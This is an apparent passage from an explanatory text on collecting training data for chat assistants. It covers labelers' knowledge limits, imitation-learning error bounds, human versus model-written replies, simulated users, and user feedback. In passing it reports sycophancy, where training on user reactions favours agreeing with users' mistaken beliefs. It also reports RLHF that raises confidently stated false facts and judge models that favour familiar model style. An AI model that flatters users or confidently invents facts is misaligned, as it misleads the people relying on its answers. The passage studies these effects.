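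Human raters have the same weakness, because a long, detailed reply looks helpful to someone who doesn't check it. Lin and colleagues trained their 70B model further on pairs of better and worse replies, with the model itself judging helpfulness. Its answers to general requests improved a lot, but wrong facts per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6. When they started from the mixture in the table and added pairs chosen for accuracy, wrong facts fell to 28.5 and correct ones rose to 25.9. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on made-up answers as debated, perhaps because the effect depends so much on what the scores reward.

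### When the model knows more than the writer

In 2022, a labeler with an encyclopedia usually had more knowledge about a given question than the model did, but the large models of 2026 often have more than the labeler. A labeler may be more knowledgeable than the model in her own field, but few people could match it across organic chemistry, Portuguese tax law and Swedish grammar.

When the model knows something the writer doesn't, her reply can't depend on it, so the loss is lowest when the model's reply doesn't depend on it either. Suppose a labeler can answer 30 of 100 chemistry questions and honestly writes "I'm not sure" for the rest, while the model could answer 90. If the questions give no hint of which ones she knows, the model learns to say "I'm not sure" 70 percent of the time. It then gets only about 27 of the 100 right, because it claims to be unsure about many questions it could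 answer.

The Decoder reports that Schulman, too, warned that wrong answers in the training data can teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg applied the point to training one model on another's replies. The new model may make up answers to questions that only the original could answer, and decline questions that only the new model could answer.

A model that copies labelers can still do better than the typical labeler. If 70 percent of them answer a question correctly and the others make scattered mistakes, a model that learns how often they give each answer and always gives the most probable one will be right every time. This fails when most labelers share a misconception.

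The writer also doesn't have to supply every fact. In Gekhman's experiments, the test questions never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning on facts it had sometimes got right before, it answered 69.9 percent of similar test questions correctly, compared with 60.1 percent after fine-tuning only on facts it had always got right. The less familiar examples taught it to use more of what it already knew. A labeler can teach a model to answer chemistry questions without knowing much chemistry, as long as her examples don't show the limits of her own knowledge.

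The labeler's limits are harder to get around when the reply requires skill. A labeler who can't see how to shorten a proof will write the long one, which then becomes the target. RLHF can partly help, since she may recognize the shorter proof as better when the model produces it, but only if she can follow it.

### Mistakes the demonstrations never contain

A labeler who has looked up the county never has to write, "I said Hubbard County earlier, but that was wrong." Her mistakes are different from the model's, and she usually corrects them before submitting the reply. The finished demonstrations therefore contain few examples of how to respond after making the kind of mistake the model will make.

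Robotics researchers had studied this problem long before chat assistants. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. If J is the total expected cost, then

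$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The other arises because a mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never got into and the training data don't cover, so every remaining step may go wrong.

Ross and colleagues cite a case in which this nearly happens. Each output depends on the one before, so a mistake lasts until a second one happens to cancel it. The expected number of wrong outputs is

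$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, 100 steps produce 4.7 wrong outputs, which is within the bound of 10. Doubling the length to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of wrong outputs, to 17.7.

Their remedy, DAgger, collects demonstrations in the situations the learner creates. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on those demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert records what she would have done at each point, including after the learner's mistakes. The researchers add these corrections to the data, train again and repeat. The extra cost then grows roughly as *u*εT, where *u* is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If *u* is 1, an error rate of one in a thousand adds about 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

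For a chat assistant, the equivalent is to let the model write half the conversation and have a labeler continue from there, with mistakes such as the wrong county left in. RLHF also trains the model on its own replies, though a score provides less information than a correction. Neither method helps much when *u* is large. A labeler can show the assistant how to apologize for naming the wrong county, but not how to restore a file it has permanently deleted.

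*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that a learner's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length. The older analysis counts how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's, while this one looks at whole sequences and training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length. When a task doubles in length, a developer then needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall steady, rather than the four times as many required under the old bound. Corrections on the learner's own mistakes bring no further guaranteed improvement without more assumptions about the learner. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer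 tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert. Small language-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results.

Language models use the logarithmic loss and the same parameters throughout, so this result is more encouraging for SFT than the older bound. But the main results assume that some setting of the learner's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. A labeler who has looked up the county violates this assumption, because no setting can make a model's reply depend on a page it never received. Labelers also answer the same question differently on different days, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return for experts who vary, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

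## Do human-written replies train better assistants than the alternatives?

A labeler's reply that contains a false claim, or relies on a fact the model lacks, can still be the best training data a company can get, depending on the alternatives. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, the main alternative to writing demonstrations was a carefully written prompt. Companies have since learned to have people compare a model's replies instead of writing their own, and to have another model write the replies.

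### What demonstrations achieved

Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a prefix to a request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the prefix that scored higher with its reward model. The prefix improved GPT-3's replies, but raters preferred those of the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

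Training on the demonstrations also worked better than training on much larger collections of converted exercises. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, raters preferred its output to the SFT model's 29.8 percent of the time. For T0, the figure was 26.8 percent. Some raters had helped produce the training data and might have favored their own style, but a second group that had produced none of it had similar preferences. But FLAN and T0 contain different tasks as well as different replies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the labelers' writing contributed.

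In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used far fewer examples to train an assistant that was competitive for its time. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of requests and replies, with no RLHF. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer better or equally good in 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43 percent with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples.

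The test somewhat favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test requests, and they acknowledge that the writers of these requests had been in contact with the people who wrote training requests.

LIMA also gives only limited support for role-play, because Zhou and colleagues wrote only 200 of its 1,000 replies while playing an assistant. Most of the others came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, where people had written for other people. The researchers discarded Stack Exchange answers containing "I" or "my", and changed wikiHow's opening "This article" to "The following answer". These steps removed many sentences that an AI could not truthfully say, without anyone having to pretend to be one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one 7B model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers selected with such filters and another on 2,000 selected without them.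 ChatGPT graded the first model's replies half a point higher on a six-point scale.

### Does fine-tuning mainly teach style?

LIMA was fine-tuned on only a thousand examples, yet it gave good answers on subjects they did not cover. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when answering users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

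If fine-tuning mainly teaches style and a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, some of a labeler's mistakes matter less. A model trained on the reply "Water it twice a day" would learn to answer questions about plants with brief advice, but it would take the advice itself from pretraining. Other mistakes would matter just as much. The reply "I killed two plants that way" presents the assistant as someone who gardens and talks about it, and a model that learns style is likely to pick that up.

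Later experiments support the hypothesis for format but not for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on math and multi-step questions made far fewer formatting errors after just 100 examples. Their answers looked right at a glance but were still wrong, and their reasoning kept improving as the researchers added examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what a chat model learns after pretraining and gives only that part to the pretrained model. This reduced a 7B model's toxicity score to zero but raised its accuracy on math problems only from 3.7 to 14 percent, still below the full chat model's.

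Part of the disagreement is about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

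This is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ on task *T*, where *P* can use the model's parameters θ without their counting toward its length. The program might contain training examples, changes to some parameters, or a prompt, so LIMA's thousand examples and OpenAI's hour of searching for a prompt are both ways of adding information. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got strong performance on some tasks with 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small image.

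But a small amount of information can still do harm. The instruction "always answer confidently" takes up 25 bytes.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested what happens when the content of the demonstrations is wrong. They took worked solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and put an error into one step, such as multiplying instead of dividing, usually carrying it through to the final answer. Then they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of correct and corrupted solutions.

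The model trained on correct solutions solved 43.6 percent of new problems within two attempts. When every example contained an error, the average fell to 13.8 percent. So a model does copy wrong content if training stops at supervised fine-tuning.

Misra and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which removed nearly all the damage. Models from all 361 versions of the data ended up at about 60 percent, and the worst was 1.83 points below the one that had started from correct solutions. Another model, which started from eight examples of false arithmetic in the right format, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0 percent for reinforcement learning without SFT. They conclude that SFT mainly teaches form and that the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning.

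This result fits Zhou's view quite well, but the recovery depended on an answer key. A program can use one to check arithmetic, but not to check whether advice saved a basil plant, and human raters may reward wrong advice that sounds right. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of problem.

### Judging replies instead of writing them

Ouyang and colleagues then trained the SFT model with RLHF, and raters preferred the result to the SFT model 73.4 percent of the time. This shows that the labelers' judgments could improve the model beyond what it had learned from their demonstrations. The demonstrations weren't necessarily bad, since the RLHF model started from them and also trained on tens of thousands of additional requests.

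One reason is that SFT can only train a model to match the written reply. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A positive score therefore meant that the reward model rated a reply above a typical demonstration, and training could push toward such replies. They also penalized the model for moving too far from the SFT model's probabilities, so some of the labelers' habits probably remained in the finished assistant.

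Meta came to rely more on people's judgments of replies after finding, to its surprise, that its fine-tuned model's outputs were often competitive with replies written by people. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its chat models, explains that Meta had set aside millions of examples from existing datasets and paid vendors for new ones, stopping at 27,540. In the two examples printed in the paper, the same person wrote both the request and the reply. In one, the annotator asked for a brutal roast with swearing, then declined the request and offered constructive feedback.

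The team then compared 180 of the human replies with replies from the model they had trained on such data, and found the model's replies "often competitive". They shifted their effort to collecting comparisons between replies, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons.

Meta reports no win rate, and 180 examples is a small sample. The model had also learned from the kind of writing it was now matching, so the check doesn't show that Meta could have skipped the demonstrations. It suggests only that, after the first 27,000 or so, another handwritten reply rarely taught the model anything new. Even that may depend on who writes the replies, because Meta found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

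Meta still paid people to play the user after it had largely stopped paying them to play the assistant. For each comparison, an annotator made up a request and then chose between two model-written replies.

Human judgments may be partly replaceable too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using preference labels that a model generated without human supervision. On average it did as well as an assistant trained with human labels, though it was worse at math and coding. The method searches for labels that are consistent with each other according to the pretrained model, so it can't discover arbitrary preferences. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. People still have to specify unusual preferences,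 through demonstrations or in some other way.

### Same questions, different writers

To find out whether human writing itself helps, researchers have to keep the requests the same and change only the replies. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, did this with questions from published benchmarks that came with human-written solutions. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, then fine-tuned two smaller models on 1,000 examples from each source. They measured the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly:

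| Questions | Model trained | Before training | Human solutions | GPT-4's | Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | Mistral 7B | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| School math | Llama 2 13B | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Algebra | Mistral 7B | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Algebra | Llama 2 13B | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense | Llama 2 13B | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

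Training on the model-written solutions produced higher scores in every row, although the gaps for Llama 2 on algebra are small enough to be due to chance. In math, training on the human solutions barely raised scores. Training on human-written answers could also damage other skills. Mistral's school math score fell from 41.3 to 25.8 percent after it trained on people's explanations of common-sense questions, but rose to 46.2 percent when it trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions instead.

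GPT-4 usually explains more than a person does, which might seem to account for the result. But when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step algebra solutions, Mistral's score dropped from 30.2 to 23.9 percent. They think the better explanation is that models find other models' wording familiar. They measure this by perplexity, which comes straight from the SFT loss *L* of a reply with *T* tokens:

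$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

Human solutions had higher perplexity than model-written ones. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. To isolate the effect of perplexity, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions into a more familiar and a less familiar set. Mistral scored 30.3 percent after training on algebra solutions with an average perplexity of 2.1, but 23.1 percent after training on paraphrases with an average of 4.7.

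This may be because SFT updates the model most strongly on unlikely tokens, so when a solution is unusually worded, much of the update changes how the model writes instead of how it solves problems.

It seems possible to keep the person's content and change only the wording. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that still had the right answer. Training on these raised Mistral's score on school math from 43.4 to 51.0 percent, even though a quarter of the solutions had been discarded.

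Letting the model write its own solutions from scratch was riskier. On common-sense questions, Mistral scored 58.6 percent after training on its own correct answers, compared with 68.0 percent after training on human ones. In many of its answers, Mistral had picked the right option for bad reasons, and the familiar wording didn't make up for that.

Both models in this study had already been through chat training, which may have adapted them to a chatbot's style. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by starting from models without chat training. They trained programming models on 944 Stack Exchange questions and general models on 407 of LIMA's requests. The replies were the human originals, a chat model's rewordings of them, or replies the chat model wrote without seeing the originals. They scored the programming models by running their code. For the general models,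 they used a chat version of Llama 3 to compare answers with GPT-4's on 2,500 requests, with a correction for length.

| Replies used for training | Code correct on first try | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Human, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Human, reworded by Llama 2 70B | 29.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B's own | 30.9% | 6.3% |
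| Human, reworded by Llama 2 13B | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B's own | 26.4% | 6.2% |

Rewording by either of the two stronger models helped here as well. Li and colleagues attribute this to consistency of style. A thousand answers from hundreds of programmers vary much more in style than a thousand from GPT-3.5, and a model learns more easily from replies that resemble each other. The effects of familiarity and consistency are hard to separate because a chatbot's replies usually have both.

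The last row is a reason to distrust the right-hand column. Llama 2 13B was the weakest of the three writers, and GPT-4 rated its general replies as less helpful and less correct than the human ones. Yet the judge gave the model trained on Llama's replies more than three times as many wins as the model trained on human replies. On code, where the judge's preferences had no influence, Llama's replies brought no advantage. The judge was itself a Llama chat model, so it may have favored their style.

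GPT-4 scored Llama 2 13B's code answers 1.7 for correctness and the human answers 3.7, yet models trained on the two sets did about equally well on the first try. As in Misra's experiment, wrong content did less harm than one would expect, but here no reinforcement learning followed to correct the effect.

Newer methods try to combine a person's content with the model's own words during training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have a model write a reply while a copy of the model that sees the demonstration acts as its teacher. They report that this teaches new tasks better than SFT on the demonstrations and causes less forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) disputes how reliable this kind of training is. The copy also sees any facts the labeler looked up, so it can favor a confident reply that the model has no basis for giving without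 those facts.

### Same writer, different requests

Other experiments vary the source of the requests but not the writer of the replies. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* compares requests people sent to chatbots with requests generated by a model. The same large Llama model answered both, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 49,052 examples of each kind. On an 80-question test graded by GPT-4, the model trained on human requests scored 6.20 out of 10, and the one trained on generated requests scored 5.61. With 200,000 examples and Google's Gemma writing the replies, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

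GPT-4's bias toward model-written text can't explain these gaps, because the same model wrote the replies in both sets being compared. Selection might explain part of the first gap, because the researchers kept only about the highest-scoring ninth of their human requests and replies.

The replies mattered more than the requests. When the researchers paired the human requests with the chatbots' original 2023 answers, the score was only 4.15, even after they picked the best answer available. With new answers from the large Llama model, it was 6.82. But this compares older models with a newer one, and no labeler wrote any of the replies.

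The advantage of human requests looks smaller in Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. Three small models averaged 0.5 to 0.8 points higher across four reasoning tests after training on human data than after training on Self-Instruct-style problems. For two of the three, training on problems generated to target the model's weaknesses beat training on human data by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Both margins are small, and these problems have definite answers, so they test something narrower than what people ask a chat assistant.

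None of these human requests came from labelers pretending to be chatbot users. The results support collecting requests from people who had their own reasons for asking, but don't show that requests invented by labelers are better than those generated by a model.

### Which comparisons hold up?

Some "human-written" replies may have come from a model. If some of the workers at Meta's vendors pasted in ChatGPT's answers, as some OpenAssistant volunteers did, part of Meta's check of 180 replies compared one model's replies with another's. In most experiments, secret pasting would make the two kinds of reply more alike and hide a real difference. It can't have affected the human solutions that Ren and colleagues used, which date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

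Their school math result is therefore the most solid evidence against human replies. It doesn't depend on a judge or come from greater length, and the gap is about 16 points for Mistral. Li's programming result also counts against human replies. But in both cases, the human writers weren't playing an assistant. Some had written brief solutions for a benchmark, such as "We use the distance formula" followed by a line of algebra, and others had answered strangers on a forum. A labeler told to write as a helpful assistant would explain more and might sound more like a chatbot.

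Lin and colleagues ran the closest test of role-played replies. They replaced some of the volunteers' replies in the OpenAssistant data with the model's own, and this made almost no difference on general requests. But the replacements came from a pretrained model that had seen a few examples, not from a strong assistant.

For math and short programs, a company with access to a strong model has good reason to use that model's replies, or at least to have it reword the human ones. The case is much less clear for a question about a dying basil plant, where no program can check the answer and a judge model may reward a familiar tone. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one model on replies from labelers who know plants and another on a strong model's replies to the same questions, then ask people with sick plants which one helped.

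## How should demonstration data be collected?

Until someone runs that experiment with sick plants, companies have to rely on existing evidence. They can decide separately how to collect requests and replies, because a labeler who can't imagine a stranger's problem may still know how to solve it.

### Requests from usage logs

Usage logs are the obvious source of requests because most people in them wanted an answer, but some logs are better than others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that WildChat's users were mostly doing everyday tasks, while people came to Chatbot Arena, the source of the LMSYS collection, to compare models.

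Even WildChat over-represents certain users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared its latest release with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, including those of about 12,000 randomly sampled users. Simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of Copilot users' tasks over six months in 2024, and from 32 to 17 percent of WildChat users' tasks over a longer period. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users, probably because they had to find the free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers.

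*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 of WildChat's 3.2 million conversations came from one source, probably somebody running an online agent. A developer who sampled WildChat requests at random would spend about 6 percent of the budget on requests from that source.

The design of a product also affects its logs. About a third of the logged queries to an assistant for physicists at the ATLAS experiment used a mode that only searched documents, typically with a few keywords. *chATLAS* (2026) reports that this mode was the default for much of the period, and that its share of queries fell sharply when the default changed.

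Adjusting the mix of topics may not be enough to correct a skewed log. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages and removing giveaways such as privacy tags. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. When they matched three pairs of collections on topic, kind of task, how users followed up and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points.

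The classifier was best at recognizing the collection in which paid workers talked to a model under instructions, identifying 86 percent of its conversations. This fits the evidence that recruited participants write differently from other users, but the collection also has its own instructions, time period and model, so payment may not be the main reason.

Logs also can't include the requests people have given up making. A gardener who twice got useless advice about a photograph may never send another. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that their phrasing of requests settled within a few sessions. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. A log collected with one model is therefore a weak guide to how people would use a better one. Dahlbäck and colleagues made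 a similar argument about databases that couldn't handle pronouns.

Privacy is the hardest of these problems to fix. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may not know that the question could become training data. Removing names helps, but a description of a rare illness in a small town can still identify a person.

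Users can also donate their histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by people who used their right under European data protection law to get a copy. These histories show how one person's use develops over months, whereas nearly 95 percent of WildChat's users appear only once. (WildChat identifies users by internet address, so it may count someone who returns from another address as a new user.) However, people with embarrassing histories are probably less likely to donate them.

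### People with their own problems, and scenarios

A company without logs can recruit people who already have the problem, as in de Vries and colleagues' ideal procedure. It could ask garden centers to refer customers whose plants are dying. Those customers would describe only what they had noticed and would find out whether the advice worked. But they would know that someone was studying their messages, so they might write more carefully than usual. Recruiting is also slow for uncommon problems. If one customer in 200 has a plant with a certain disease, the company has to approach about 200 customers to get one request about it.

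Written scenarios can produce that request immediately. Vague, hand-written ones like those of Frommherz and Zarcone give participants less wording to copy, but they still assign the goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that assigning the goal hides the fact that real customers can lose interest. A participant told to buy a flight will not decide during the conversation to stay home instead.

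### Simulated users

The cheapest way to get requests is to have a language model write them. Developers usually tell an assistant such as GPT-4o to play a user with a certain goal. They can instead train a model to predict the users' turns in logged conversations, summing the SFT loss over the user's tokens rather than the assistant's.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Flipping the Dialogue*. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer about 61 percent of the time, although a person who knew the answer would have no reason to ask. It also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had. On a 0-to-100 measure of this, GPT-4o scored 1.4 and the researchers' user model, UserLM-8b, scored 63.5.

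Several studies from 2026 measured other differences. *AutoSim* compared simulated and real users of a conversational search system. Liu, Yun and colleagues (*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*) gave simulated users the same tasks that real users had in 1,000 logged conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*) had 451 paid participants and 31 simulators play customers of an airline and a shop. Gul, Laban and colleagues (*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*) tracked when users revealed each part of what they wanted. Chen took 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and had a model write the customer's next message at several points in them.

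| Measure | People | Models told to play a user |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message (*AutoSim*) | 12.8 | 37.5 |
| Users' words per conversation (Liu and colleagues) | 150 | 309 to 2,102 |
| Short turns (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite turns (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Share of the task revealed in the first message (Gul and colleagues) | 56% | 70 to 77% |
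| Messages resisting the sale, among customers who never bought (Chen) | 25.1% | 13.5% |

These differences make an assistant's job easier. Zhou and colleagues tested an agent that succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The people were also playing assigned customers, so real customers might have been even harder to help.

Simulated users also tend to know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with a user's belief. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but a GPT-based model playing that user said the argument was wrong, correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge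 model considered false, this simulator pushed back 58 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real users. Two Claude models came closer to real users in how much more they pushed back after disagreement than after agreement, but they pushed back far too often overall.

Better instructions help only a little. When Huang told the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown, it still disputed false claims much more than people do. Chen told simulated customers that they could be bored or impatient. They showed less interest on average, but the wrong customers lost interest, including some whose real counterparts went on to buy.

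*PersonaForge* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Annotators judged 72 percent of its simulated conversations and 75 percent of the real ones to be from a real user. With 16 conversations of each kind, this can't rule out a sizable difference. The annotators also judged 62 percent of the weakest simulations to be real, so they were easy to convince. In *AutoSim*, a trained classifier could still distinguish simulated sessions from real ones fairly well after every change of prompt. Simulated requests can each look plausible even when the set contains far too many long, polite ones.

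Models trained on users' messages seem more promising, though the evidence is mixed. When one such model, UserLM-8b, replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, GPT-4o's score as the assistant on math and programming tasks fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no human users attempted the same tasks, and UserLM-8b added demands of its own in 44 percent of conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most of the ordinary assistants did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It had been trained on open-ended chats, whereas the test required following a detailed brief.

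The successor, UserLM-2.0, is trained against a second model that tries to tell its conversations from real ones. Gul and colleagues retrain this detector regularly because UserLM-2.0 otherwise learns a narrow trick that fools it. They count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80 percent of the task, ends properly, avoids certain basic errors and passes at least one of three tests of naturalness. By this standard, 46.2 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 6.7 percent for the best ordinary assistant and 80.2 percent for real conversations. For tasks with seven pieces of information, only 12.6 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid.

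Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether practice with a simulated user makes an assistant better for people. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, each with a different simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant that practiced with an ordinary model playing a user won 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. The one that practiced with a model trained on WildChat users won 58 percent.

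That is a good argument for learning from real users, but a model trained on their messages also reproduces the flaws of the log. Suh and Chang could tell which collection a user model had learned from by reading the conversations it generated. If few people in WildChat look up opening hours, few of the users simulated from it probably will either. Simulated users are weak evidence of what people will ask, and are most useful for finding flaws cheaply before real people encounter them.

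### Who supplies the reply?

A labeler who writes a reply from scratch supplies all of its knowledge and wording. This is the best method when the model can't produce a good reply at all, for example because the question is about a new procedure. But it can also bring in other things the labeler knows, such as that there is a garden center on Mill Road.

If she edits a model's draft instead, most of the wording comes from the model. Suppose the draft recommends watering "daily" and she changes this to "weekly". If the draft came from the model in training, that model already gives most of its words a high probability, say 0.9, but might give "weekly" only 0.01. By the formula for the slope of the SFT loss, the push is 0.99 toward "weekly" and 0.1 toward each word she left alone. Training acts mainly on her correction, which is what the company is paying for. But any mistake she overlooks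 also becomes part of the target, and editors probably overlook more mistakes in a fluent draft than they would make when writing from scratch. If the draft came from a different model, the assistant also learns that model's voice.

Choosing among several drafts leaves all the wording to the model. The labeler contributes only her judgment, and she can't choose a reply that isn't there. If each draft independently has probability *p* of being good, the chance of at least one good draft among *n* is

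$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each draft has a 20 percent chance of being good, four drafts will include a good one 59 percent of the time, and 16 drafts will 97 percent of the time. For a fact the model has never learned, that chance may be close to zero, and more drafts won't help. The labeler also has to recognize the good draft. Wen and colleagues asked people and models which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right about 60 percent of the time, while a model trained on labels it had generated itself was right about 80 percent of the time. When a model is that much better than people at a task, training it on their choices can make it worse.

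An expert can also write criteria for a good reply and leave the wording to the model. In WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat that Suh and colleagues used for testing, each request comes with a checklist of about 11 questions, such as whether the reply acknowledges a particular complaint the user made. A judge model checks each answer against the list, and a developer can use the resulting scores to select replies for SFT or as rewards in reinforcement learning. The assistant then learns what the expert considers important without copying her sentences, but it also learns to ignore whatever she forgot to list. If a plant expert lists drainage, light and watering, but not whether the plant is already dead, the assistant may give thorough advice on reviving a dead plant.

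In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles that apply to all requests at once. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model answered requests meant to provoke harmful replies. The model then criticized each answer using one of the principles and revised it, and the revised answers became SFT targets. In a second stage, a model used the principles to compare replies, and these comparisons replaced human judgments of harmfulness in reinforcement learning. People still judged which replies were helpful.

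Such lists have since grown into long documents like Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about the text of the company's safety rules before they answer. Principles can also be very short. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant without human labels, and their only description of a good reply was that it should be "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the reply it was compared with.

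With this method, the people who write the principles decide what the assistant should aim for, but what the model has learned about words like "helpful" determines what that means in a given case. This works for widely shared ideas, but principles about helpfulness don't supply local facts such as a clinic's telephone number.

### Users can approve of a reply that harms them

Companies can also let users judge replies, either with a thumbs-up button or by watching how they respond. This way, labelers don't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But people can like a reply that does them no good. A gardener who reads "Your basil will recover if you water it twice a day" may be delighted and give it a thumbs-up, because she won't learn the advice was wrong until the plant dies several days later.

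Real users can react more favorably to false replies than to true ones. In Huang's data, people pushed back after 19.3 percent of the assistant's correct challenges to their views, but only 12.2 percent of its endorsements of mistaken views. If a developer treated pushback as a sign of a bad reply, training would favor agreeing with users' mistakes over correcting them. A model judged what was correct, and the conversations were not randomly assigned, but the direction of the difference fits research findings on sycophancy.

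Conversation logs rarely record what the user did afterward. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 logged conversations in which people asked for help with buying something. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message on the subject, and none of the 67 showed whether the person bought anything. Chen's records were unusually good because 793 of the conversations ended in a verified payment, but a payment shows only that the agent made a sale, not that the customer benefited from joining a matchmaking service.

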